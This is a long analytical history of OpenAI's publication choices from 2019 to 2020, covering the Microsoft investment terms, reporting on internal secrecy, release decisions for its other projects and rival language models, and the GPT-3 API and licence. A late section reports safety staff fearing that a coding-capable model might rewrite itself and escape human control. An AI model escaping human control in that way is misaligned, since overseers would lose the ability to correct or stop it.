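Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019 without disclosing its exact terms. Court exhibits described by GeekWire have since filled in much of the detail, and Fortune's AI editor obtained some of it at the time, in emailed answers from Brockman. According to these sources, Microsoft received:

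- an option to invest a second billion
- exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing
- a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology
- the position of preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI
- the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used by late July
- a capped return, at a multiple that OpenAI refused to disclose

Microsoft also gained a say in how the partnership was run. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them on its own. If the 85% includes the whole $1 billion, the other investors together had put in only about $180 million, far less than the $500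 million that Scott had heard OpenAI was raising.

In March, OpenAI had publicly written that it was willing to merge with another "value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race at the expense of safety. Four months later Microsoft, its largest investor, could veto a merger, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Microsoft had presumably accepted, like every other investor, that the Charter came first, and OpenAI could have argued that this obliged Microsoft to consent. But OpenAI would have had to win that argument against the company that supplied both its money and its computers.

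None of the decisions on the list concerns publishing, so Microsoft could not use this veto to stop OpenAI from releasing a paper or a model. OpenAI soon released both, including the third GPT-2 model in August 2019 and the full one in November, when Microsoft was already its dominant investor. These releases are better evidence against the simple version of the structure explanation than the ones in May, when OpenAI LP had only its first backers.

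Microsoft's stated reasons for investing did not depend on secrecy either. Hood, its finance chief, told colleagues on 14 July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more money from Azure than from any return on the investment. Like OpenAI's critics, she was unimpressed by the cap. She wrote that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

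The deal most plausibly affected openness through licensing. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), Brockman said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said it would use the income to pay for building AGI and would refuse any licence contrary to its mission. But OpenAI could no longer sell Microsoft or anyone else a licence to what it had published under a permissive one, as it had the first GPT. This gave it an incentive to hold back its next model, even if Microsoft never asked it to.

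GPT-2 was a poor test of that incentive because OpenAI had already committed to releasing it in stages. The incentive would apply to the next model, GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

Direct evidence that Microsoft pushed for revenue comes from later years. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, according to notes kept by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal that people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before they would justify the next investment. In March 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. The later evidence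 does not show that Microsoft applied the same pressure in 2019, when the sums were much smaller and OpenAI had no product.

Some critics doubted that the new structure changed anything. Ben Recht, a professor of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed in the original nonprofit was fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". If Recht was right, OpenAI had a commercial motive from the beginning and OpenAI LP only made it visible. But this view cannot explain why OpenAI gave away so much for three years, unless openness was also good for hiring, as Sutskever said in 2016.

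### Reporting on secrecy inside OpenAI

The best-known account of how OpenAI worked after these changes is Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (MIT Technology Review, February 2020). Hao drew on three days at the company's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. She found that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it presented itself in public. In her account, fierce competitiveness and growing pressure to raise money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Many current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. She described a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", protecting its image and keeping its employees loyal.

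The article reached a wide audience through summaries. The Next Web described a company "buckling under the weight of its grand ambition". *OpenAI Under Fire*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized Hao's argument as a charge that OpenAI had "swapped its ideals for cash". This oversimplifies it, since she blamed competitiveness as well as money.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the *Technology Review* feature in any detail. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, started a thread asking for the company's reply, but nobody who joined the discussion quoted one. Most of the defence came from outsiders. Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers and a past critic of OpenAI, thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation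 to justify it. One participant in the thread suspected that an editor had sharpened the headline and tone.

Another participant accepted that the tone was harsher than the content but thought two of the criticisms were fair. The first was that people will expect a laboratory called OpenAI to be open, whatever its Charter says, because most will never read it. The second was that OpenAI's announcements, including the one about Microsoft's investment, were written as if the company were sure it could build AGI.

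Kambhampati had a point about revelations, since the quoted findings are general and most rest on people whom readers cannot identify. But former employees who fear retaliation are unlikely to give their names, and a reporter who speaks to nearly three dozen people is well placed to describe an atmosphere even if she cannot prove each incident. Hao's findings are therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had become guarded, but much weaker evidence about why it withheld any particular model.

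Secrecy towards reporters is also different from withholding research. A laboratory can forbid its staff to talk to journalists and still publish its weights, and OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 only three months before the article appeared. Hao adds that OpenAI was guarded about more than dangerous models. Fear of misuse can explain why a company keeps a language model off the internet, but not why former employees are afraid to discuss working there. The need to protect a reputation with investors, recruits and rivals is a more natural explanation for their fear.

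However, she also found that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the laboratory thought it likely within 15 years. The vote was mostly for fun, but it shows that Irpan was right about the kind of people who worked there. Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Many of his colleagues in 2020 believed they were getting close, so they could have accepted more secrecy in good faith, even though they also held shares that secrecy might make more valuable.

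## OpenAI's other projects and other developers' language models, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI's work on games, robots and music helps test the three explanations because hardly anyone could misuse it. Publishing all of this work and withholding only text models would have supported the safety explanation, and publishing everything until March 2019 and then stopping would have supported the structure explanation, but OpenAI did neither.

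### Ten projects outside text

In this table, "none announced" means that OpenAI offered no download when it presented the work.

| Date | Project | Paper | Code | Trained weights | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Simulated robot tasks | Yes | Learning method | None announced | Eight tasks |
| July 2018 | Dactyl, a robot hand that turns a block | Yes | None announced | None announced | In part, in 2020 |
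| June 2018 to April 2019 | OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2 | In December 2019 | None announced | None announced | The game belongs to its maker, Valve |
| 25 April 2019 | MuseNet, which composes music | No | None announced | None announced; free online demo | Not applicable |
| September 2019 | Hide-and-seek | Yes | For the game, not the training system | A few sample players | Yes |
| October 2019 | Robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube | Yes | None announced | None announced | In part, in 2020 |
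| 21 November 2019 | Safety Gym | Yes | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| 3 December 2019 | Procgen | Yes | Yes | None announced | 16 games |
| 2020 | Robogym, simulated robots | No | For the environments | None announced | Yes |
| 30 April 2020 | Jukebox, which generates songs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

OpenAI gave environments away before and after it announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019. In February 2018 it released eight simulated robot tasks, such as sliding a puck to a target. According to its *Ingredients for robotics research*, OpenAI had used the tasks to train programs that worked on physical robots. It also released code for a training method, hindsight experience replay. Normally a program learns nothing from missing the target, because every miss earns the same score. This method treats the place where the puck stopped as the target, so the program learns how to send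 a puck there.

Twenty-one months later, after Microsoft had invested, OpenAI released Safety Gym on similar terms. In its simulations, robots have to cross a cluttered floor, and every collision adds to a total that the program should keep below a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) reported that standard algorithms with an adjustable penalty for collisions had beaten an algorithm designed for such problems, which contradicted earlier research. OpenAI released the code so that others could repeat the experiments. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code has the same MIT licence as the first GPT.

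Safety Gym fits the commitment in OpenAI's Charter to spread safety research. OpenAI hoped that developers would use it to work together on safety and that governments might one day use such measurements to set standards. In the announcement, OpenAI also thanked a colleague for "liaising on open source release guidelines", so by November 2019 it had some internal rules about what to publish, though it did not describe them there.

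In December, OpenAI then released Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that generate unlimited new levels, so a program cannot do well by memorising the levels it trained on. In OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), some programs needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning team already used Procgen as its standard platform. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) also published the training code for *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*.

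These releases are compatible with all three explanations, since an environment is hard to misuse and earns little money, and a rival who trains on it still has to solve the tasks. But they count against the idea that OpenAI generally stopped sharing its research once it had investors.

### The training system OpenAI kept

OpenAI released less from its largest experiments, starting before the conversion. The best known was a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players defend their bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learned by playing against itself. One group of machines ran the games at about half their normal speed, another chose the moves, and a third adjusted the neural network based on the results. A central store passed the newest version of the network back to the machines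 choosing the moves. The program played its current self in 80% of games and older versions of itself in the rest.

Training OpenAI Five took ten months and about 770 petaflop-days of computing, some 800 times as much as the first GPT used. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none.

OpenAI did not release Rapid, the software it used to train at scale. The learning algorithm in Rapid was PPO, which anyone could already download as part of Baselines. In its report on the match, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had expected to need new algorithms but had needed scale instead, and that achieving this scale "was the bulk of our research effort".

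Rapid also trained the robot hands. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (July 2018) described how Dactyl practised turning a block in simulation, collecting about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the same code later trained a hand that could solve the cube 60% of the time, or 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. OpenAI announced no code or weights for either hand. In 2020 it released *Robogym*, which contains simulated robot hands and arms but no trained controllers.

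Hide-and-seek was a partial exception. In this project, two teams of simulated players discovered tactics that nobody had taught them, such as building shelters out of boxes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) counts six successive phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. OpenAI published the game, the tests it used to evaluate the players and a few trained players to watch. It did not publish the training system, which, according to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, also trained OpenAI Five and Dactyl. In May 2024 a user of OpenAI's *multi-agent-emergence-environments* was still asking whether anybody could reproduce the training.

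Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for keeping these systems private. Someone might have used OpenAI Five to cheat in online matches, but it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its developers had to adapt it whenever Valve changed the rules. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters, not many more than the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had published in February 2019 even though it could write text. The weights of the network that controlled the robot hand are useless without the hand.

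The dates are a problem for the structure explanation. OpenAI presented Dactyl seven weeks before it registered the partnership, and it had been reticent about Dota before that. In August 2017, while still a charity, it revealed an earlier program that played Dota one against one. Just afterwards, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) declined to speculate about the program's importance because OpenAI had released so few details. His remark came too soon to show that OpenAI meant to keep the details private for good, but it fits the later pattern.

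OpenAI had commercial plans at all of these dates, though. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company in August 2017, and Altman was designing the capped investment throughout the first half of 2018. He had also offered Xbox a share of OpenAI's technology in return for sponsoring the Dota work. The comparison can therefore show whether OpenAI's habits changed when the investors arrived, but not how it would have behaved without commercial plans.

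Competition explains the decision to keep Rapid private somewhat better, because DeepMind was working on a similar program for the game StarCraft and OpenAI compared the two when it announced its victory. Keeping Rapid private may have preserved a lead for a while. But in December 2019 Berner and colleagues published the network design, reward function, training settings and layout of the machines, along with evidence that a familiar algorithm was enough with sufficient computing power. A rival as rich as Google could have done a great deal with that information. OpenAI had also been running Rapid on Google's cloud, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to keep the system secret from Google.

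Some of the withholding was probably for practical reasons. The Dota team changed its network about once every two weeks and built its software around its own machines, so making that software usable by outsiders would have been a large job with no scientific benefit. The weights would also have gone out of date as the game changed. None of the three explanations covers work that a laboratory never gets round to releasing, so each "none announced" in the table is weaker evidence of a policy than it looks.

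OpenAI let outsiders use OpenAI Five without giving them the weights. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play with or against it online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it. OpenAI ran the event to research whether clever players could find a weakness. Four days after the event closed, OpenAI put another model on its website in the same way.

### MuseNet and Jukebox

MuseNet composes four-minute pieces for up to ten instruments. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of thousands of MIDI files, which record a piece's notes but not its sound, to predict the next note much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. OpenAI's *MuseNet* (2019), published six weeks after the company announced OpenAI LP, let visitors give the model a composer and an opening and hear what it produced. OpenAI published no paper, code or weights.

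MuseNet fits the structure explanation best of the ten projects. The model was harmless, people enjoyed using it, and the closure came soon after the conversion. But OpenAI did not charge for it and asked users not to charge for the music. The closure may have had other causes. Two websites had donated large collections of files, perhaps for this project only, and OpenAI warned that it could not guarantee the music was free from copyright claims. The recommended citation names a single author, Christine Payne, and refers to a blog post, so this may have been a small project that never led to a paper or a public repository.

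A year later OpenAI did the opposite with Jukebox, a more troublesome music model, and released its weights and code. Jukebox generates sound directly, including singing, in the style of a chosen artist. OpenAI had collected 1.2 million songs from the web to train it, and its largest component had 5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the full GPT-2. The release accompanied the paper *Jukebox* (2020) on 30 April 2020, nine months after Microsoft's investment and about six weeks before OpenAI opened its paid API. Payne was one of the paper's three main authors.

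This is the strongest evidence in the table against the claim that investors made OpenAI close its models. It also fits poorly with the safety explanation. In 2018 Clark warned Congress about software that fakes images, audio and video of people. Jukebox, which imitates singers, is much closer to that than MuseNet is. If OpenAI had ranked its music models by danger, it would have published MuseNet and hesitated over Jukebox. Clark and Brundage, who had handled GPT-2, both commented on the Jukebox release, so they had a chance to object.

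The structure explanation could still hold in a narrower form, in which OpenAI withheld only what it might be able to sell. OpenAI's *Jukebox* reports that the model took about nine hours to produce one minute of music, and that the sound was noisy. Ten musicians who tried it early did not find it immediately useful in their work. This made Jukebox a poor commercial prospect, whereas MuseNet was quick enough to run as an interactive website. But slowness and noise also made Jukebox less useful to a forger, so, as with text, commercial value is hard to separate from danger as a reason for withholding a model.

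OpenAI still published the weights of a large, expensive model, Jukebox, in the spring of 2020. Its decision to withhold GPT-3 a few weeks later was therefore specific to that one model, or to language models, and not part of a policy covering everything it made.

### What other developers did with their language models

Between May 2019 and January 2020, several organisations with different legal forms trained language models at least as large as GPT-2, and each had to decide whether to release its models.

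| Model and date | Developer | Legal form | Parameters | What the developer offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, May 2019 | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Public university and nonprofit | 1.5 billion | Code and smaller models to everyone; at first, the largest only to researchers who applied |
| HAIM, August 2019 | AI21 Labs | Start-up with investors | 1.5 billion | Online demonstration of the full model |
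| Megatron-LM, August 2019 | NVIDIA | Company with public shareholders | 8.3 billion | Paper and code, but not these weights |
| CTRL, September 2019 | Salesforce | Company with public shareholders | 1.6 billion | Paper, code and weights |
| T5, October 2019 | Google | Company with public shareholders | 11 billion | Paper, code and weights in every size |
| Meena, January 2020 | Google | Company with public shareholders | 2.6 billion | Paper only |

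Grover is the closest match for GPT-2. It was the same size, and its makers had no investors and no product. It was also more obviously dangerous, since they built it to write fake news articles. *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, argued that this was a reason to release it, because Grover's skill at writing fake news made it good at detecting machine-written news. In the team's tests, Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best detector built on another model reached 73%. But OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 was not a generator, which weakens the argument.

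The Grover team published its code and smaller models but still restricted its largest model, giving it to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. The team was much less selective than OpenAI, which had four academic partners by August. The University of Washington's *Grover* (2019) later described the models as publicly released, without distinguishing between sizes.

A university and a nonprofit, with nothing to sell, also restricted their strongest Grover model for a time. This is good evidence that a laboratory can withhold weights without a commercial motive, though the team did not reach the decision independently. Its members wrote that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had partly inspired them. The team's openness also made that staged release less effective, because two Brown University students rebuilt GPT-2 that summer by adapting Grover's published code.

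Salesforce, a shareholder-owned business software company, published its language model CTRL in full, including the weights, about two months before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. Users could steer the style and subject of CTRL's output by putting a label at the start of the text. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the problem of misuse to information security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Salesforce released the model after seeking advice on misuse from experts at the Partnership on AI and the outside members of its own ethics council.

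Megatron-LM was NVIDIA's method for splitting a language model across many processors when it was too big for one. NVIDIA used 512 of its own processors to train the 8.3-billion-parameter version, and published the code but not that version's weights. This choice is easier to explain by NVIDIA's business than by its legal form, because a company that sells processors gains more when other people train enormous models than when they download a finished one.

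The two Google models make the cleanest comparison because their developer had the same legal form, shareholders and wealth in both cases. In October 2019 Google published T5 with its code, its weights in five sizes up to 11 billion parameters, and software for rebuilding its training data. It released all five sizes together, though the largest had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2. Three months later it announced Meena, a chatbot trained on social media conversations. Human judges assessed whether Meena's replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. The average of the two rates was 79%, compared with 86% for replies by people. Google published a paper about Meena but did not release the weights or a public demonstration. It said it was withholding a demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, and that it was still considering whether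 to share the weights with researchers.

Size and cost cannot explain why Google withheld Meena, since it released T5, which was four times larger. Google trained T5 to fill gaps in text, and its users mostly adapted it to particular tasks such as summarising or answering questions. Meena could talk to people about anything, so it could insult or mislead them at length. This makes Google's stated safety reason believable, but the choice doesn't prove it. An all-purpose chatbot was also a likelier product than a specialist tool, and bad output from a chatbot carrying Google's name could have done more damage to the company's reputation.

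HAIM is the weakest of the comparisons. AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv, designed it to write the passage between a given beginning and ending, and let visitors try the full model online. In 2021 the company offered Jurassic-1, a family of much larger models, through an API. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* calls these the first generation of models that the company was "making available for widespread use", which implies that it had not considered HAIM widely available.

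### What predicts a release

In these cases, a developer's legal form was a poor predictor of how openly it released its models. Companies with shareholders developed the two most openly released models, CTRL and T5, but also the most closed, Meena. Grover, which came from nonprofit developers, fell in between.

What a developer sold is a better guide to whether it released its model. Google made most of its money from advertising, Salesforce from business software and NVIDIA from processors, so each could give away a language model without losing its main income. AI21 Labs did intend to sell language models. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* described its plan as a challenge to OpenAI in selling language processing as a service. OpenAI had no such business when it published the full GPT-2 in 2019, but it had one by June 2020.

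This suggests a better version of the structure explanation, that OpenAI closed its language models when it began to depend on selling access to them. In this version, the capped-profit company matters only because it needed a product to sell. A charity that charged for access would have had the same reason to keep the weights private.

The evidence for this is slight, because AI21 is a single case and it followed OpenAI's example. The six models in the table are also not a fair sample, since they are among the ones people still discuss, and the table would omit any laboratory that trained a language model and told nobody. The developers also influenced one another, which makes their decisions weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The Grover team borrowed from OpenAI's staged release, and Salesforce consulted a body that was working with OpenAI on publication norms.

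Cost is the largest difficulty in comparing these cases with GPT-3. Copying GPT-2 cost about $50,000, which a company could give away without much thought. When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, the largest language model anyone could download was T5, with 11 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. No other developer had yet had to decide whether to give away a model of GPT-3's size, so none of these cases can show what a charity would have done with one. AI21 faced that decision a year later with Jurassic-1, whose largest version had 178 billion parameters. It kept the weights private and let anyone sign up to use the model, but it was a start-up with a product to sell.

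## GPT-3, the API and the Microsoft licence, 2020

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Two weeks later it began offering the model through an API, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. OpenAI never published the weights, but the paper disclosed much of the research behind the model and gave more technical detail than the GPT-2 paper had.

### What the paper disclosed

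GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It lists every model's number of layers, learning rate and the amount of text it processed at each step.

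"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether a large enough model could pick up a new task without further training. In the few-shot setting, the text given to GPT-3 contained worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question. The model continued the pattern with its weights unchanged. On a test of predicting a passage's missing last word, where the full GPT-2 had scored 63%, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them. It answered 71% of the questions in one trivia test, beating a system that could look things up in 21 million documents. It did worse on a set of real search questions, getting 30% where the best system got about 45%. It was little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

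Brown and colleagues also published the mixture of training data:

| Source | Tokens | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2, a larger version of GPT-2's dataset | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, explained how OpenAI had cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI trained a simple program to tell carefully chosen text from raw web pages, kept mostly the pages it scored highly, and removed near-duplicates. The paper was much vaguer about the books, describing Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based". In 2018 OpenAI had named the book collection behind the first GPT, so it had become less open on this point.

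OpenAI had become more open about how much computing it used. Howard had to guess the figure for GPT-2, but Brown and colleagues gave it for all eight new models and showed the calculation. The largest took about 3,640 petaflop-days, about 3,800 times as much as the first GPT. They also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect on each test and left out the worst-affected results. They tested for bias too, and found that GPT-3 was more likely to produce a male word than a female one after 83% of 388 job titles.

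A well-funded rival could learn a lot from what OpenAI published, including the main new finding, that scale worked. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, called the approach "not novel" because GPT-2 had used the same mechanism.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It describes a field in which researchers publish papers at conferences and their colleagues expect them to put the software online as well. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model for download. Shevlane writes that "the best description of the model is the model itself", and without it other scientists could read GPT-3's reported scores but could not check them.

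| Part | GPT-2, by November 2019 | GPT-3, by September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Published | Published |
| Weights | All four sizes | None of the eight sizes |
| Code for the main training run | Withheld | Withheld |
| Computing used in training | Not in the original paper | Published |
| Training data | About 3% released | Described but not released |
| Use of the largest model | Anyone could download it | Approved API customers; Microsoft under licence |

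OpenAI's public *gpt-3* repository contains unfiltered samples of the model's writing, the arithmetic and word puzzles used to test it, language statistics for the training data and a short description of the model. It lists no weights or training code.

### How the API worked

Developers had to fine-tune the first GPT for each task, which they could do only because they had the weights. A GPT-3 customer could set up a task by typing a few examples. This made an API practical and made it easier for OpenAI to sell access to a model without releasing it, whatever its reasons for doing so.

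OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June as a private beta, a trial that people had to apply to join. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), there was a waiting list and the first two months were free. Eight companies had tried it before the launch, including Reddit, which was exploring whether it could help moderate content. The Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2, also had access.

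OpenAI required applications to pass a "production review" before launch. It asked who would use the application, how it might go wrong and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text about anything. It suggested ways to make them safer, such as having a person check the output or limiting its length. After launch, OpenAI could cut off any customer whose product caused harm, which it said included harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support).

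OpenAI revised the announcement on 18 September 2020, so some of these rules may be newer than the launch. On launch day, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's threat to cut off harmful users, but neither it nor The Next Web mentioned a production review. In June OpenAI was still "developing usage guidelines with users", and by September it had written them. The original announcement already gave the reasons for not publishing the weights. VentureBeat quoted most of the passage on misuse and the last sentence of the passage on model size, and paraphrased the one on money.

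Academic researchers had less access to GPT-3 than to GPT-2, which anyone can study without asking permission. By September, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, which it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers", giving priority to work on fairness.

### OpenAI's three reasons

In the announcement, OpenAI said it had released an API "instead of open-sourcing the models" because sales would help pay for its work, the models were too large for most people to run, and it could respond to misuse.

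| Reason | Did it apply to GPT-2? | Does it depend on having investors? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | No, OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 | No, a charity can also charge for access | Not in 2020, since OpenAI gave no figures |
| Size | No, one processor could run it | No | Yes, from the paper |
| Control of misuse | Yes, it was the main reason for the delay | No | Only in part |

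The first reason OpenAI listed was revenue. In February 2019 it had explained its GPT-2 decision entirely by the danger of misuse, but in June 2020 it wrote that commercial sales would help to fund research, safety and policy. This is the plainest support in OpenAI's own words for the narrower structure explanation, that OpenAI closed its language models once it began to depend on selling access to them.

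Publishing GPT-3's weights would have put the income from the API at risk, whether OpenAI was a charity or a company. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 took only a few cents' worth of electricity. Any company with enough processors could have downloaded the weights and sold the same service, probably for less, since it would not have had to recover the cost of training.

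OpenAI's need for the money is harder to judge. VentureBeat put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million, little more than 1% of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. That cost alone did not force OpenAI to sell anything, although the company expected to spend billions on GPT-3's successors.

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also provided the cluster of processors on which Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3. Without the 2019 deal, OpenAI might have had no model of this size to sell or withhold. On this account, the capped-profit company led to the closure because it paid for a valuable model, even if no investor asked OpenAI to keep it private.

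OpenAI wrote that its models were so expensive to run that it was "hard for anyone except larger companies to benefit" from them. This was true of the largest, GPT-3. VentureBeat put its memory requirement at over 350 gigabytes, about two bytes per parameter. The processors OpenAI trained it on hold at most 32 gigabytes each, so a user would have needed at least eleven. At the same two bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 needs about three gigabytes.

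But this is a reason to offer an API, not a reason to withhold the weights. A small business that could not run GPT-3 would have lost nothing if a university had been able to run it. The sentence makes better sense as a worry that, if only large companies could run the model, publishing it would mainly have helped them. That is close to what Karpathy had told Musk in 2018 about doing open research beside Google, but OpenAI did not make that argument in public.

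Size does not explain why OpenAI withheld the smaller GPT-3 models. Four of the eight GPT-3 models had fewer parameters than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, would have fitted on a single processor and was about the size of Google's T5, which was also public. OpenAI could have started another staged release with the smallest model, as it had in 2019, but it published none of them.

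Fear of misuse explains this only partly. The smaller GPT-3 models were trained on far more text than GPT-2 and were strong for their size. Given examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG at predicting missing words. That might justify caution about the mid-sized models, but hardly about one with 125 million parameters. Revenue explains it for every size, because OpenAI was selling access to several of the models, not just the largest.

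Brundage had already made the same argument about misuse of GPT-2, that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The argument doesn't depend on having investors, since Grover's nonprofit developers had also restricted their largest model.

OpenAI's argument that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse fits awkwardly with the GPT-3 paper it had published two weeks earlier. Brown and colleagues had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. Since the burst of interest after GPT-2, they had found fewer experiments and "no successful deployments". The professional threat analysts they consulted had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. Part of the explanation was that language models were unreliable. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, somebody still has to read everything it produces. Brown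 and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not immediate".

In November 2019 OpenAI treated the absence of misuse as a reason to publish GPT-2. In June 2020 it had similar evidence but chose not to publish GPT-3. A defender of OpenAI could answer that the evidence was about older models and that GPT-3 was much better. Brown and colleagues expected greater reliability to attract malicious users eventually, and they called the difficulty people had in recognising GPT-3's news articles "a concerning milestone". A program selected the articles for that experiment by length, whereas a person picked out the best of GPT-2's articles for Kreps and McCain's first test.

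OpenAI's case for keeping GPT-3's weights private would be stronger if it had set a test for releasing them later. With GPT-2 it promised to discuss its decision again after six months, and by August 2019 it had said what would stop the full release. For GPT-3 it promised only to "broaden access over time", by which it meant more API customers. Without such a test, OpenAI could cite the risk of misuse to keep the weights private indefinitely, which its plan to earn revenue from the API also required.

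Outsiders could read the rules but check little else, because OpenAI alone decided whom to refuse or cut off, and it alone could see what customers were doing. Under the heading "Missed opportunity", Shevlane discusses how people were using GPT-3.

### From "not commercial products" to a first product

When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it wrote that it was developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a long-term return only after it had created safe AGI. In June 2020 it released a commercial product, the API, and published an answer to the question "Why did OpenAI decide to release a commercial product?"

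In its 2019 statement, OpenAI described its work at the time but did not promise that the work would stay the same. The draft that Altman had sent Musk also allowed licensing and other income that did not distract from research. OpenAI seems to have seen the API as this kind of income. It wrote that the product had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology", and that many of its own teams were using it.

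But OpenAI had left the remark about licensing out of the published statement, and by July 2019 it had made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology. The Next Web contrasted the launch with the founders' 2015 aim of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In June 2020 OpenAI gave the need for financial return as one reason for releasing the product.

OpenAI added a second justification, that it could learn how to deploy AI safely only by watching what happened when customers used it. OpenAI kept this belief in its later practice of "iterative deployment", though some of its staff disagreed with the belief.

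### The argument inside OpenAI

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), OpenAI's safety staff were especially worried by how well GPT-3 wrote computer code. They feared that a program with this skill might rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway, and largely overruled the safety staff when they kept asking for tighter limits.

Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, did not object to building the model. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) describes his view as speeding up AI development while "throttling AI adoption". She reports that he argued for making the next language model as large as possible, to extend OpenAI's lead, without releasing it straight away. Amodei left with several colleagues to found a rival company, Anthropic. According to Hao, they distrusted Altman partly because they thought he had not been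 open with them about the Microsoft deal.

The disagreement was over whether to offer even the API, not whether to publish the weights, and the people most worried about safety wanted less access to GPT-3 than OpenAI gave. If they had won, outsiders would probably have had a paper but no model, at least for a time. So commercial pressure may well have made GPT-3 more available than it would otherwise have been. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the structure explanation, in which money only reduces access. It fits better with a form in which money determined what kind of access people got.

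A weakness in Amodei's position was that the paper he helped write explained how to build GPT-3, so rivals who wanted to erase OpenAI's lead could learn more from it than from the API. According to SuperSummary, however, it was after seeing what the API could do that Google, Facebook and Chinese companies all began work on similar models.

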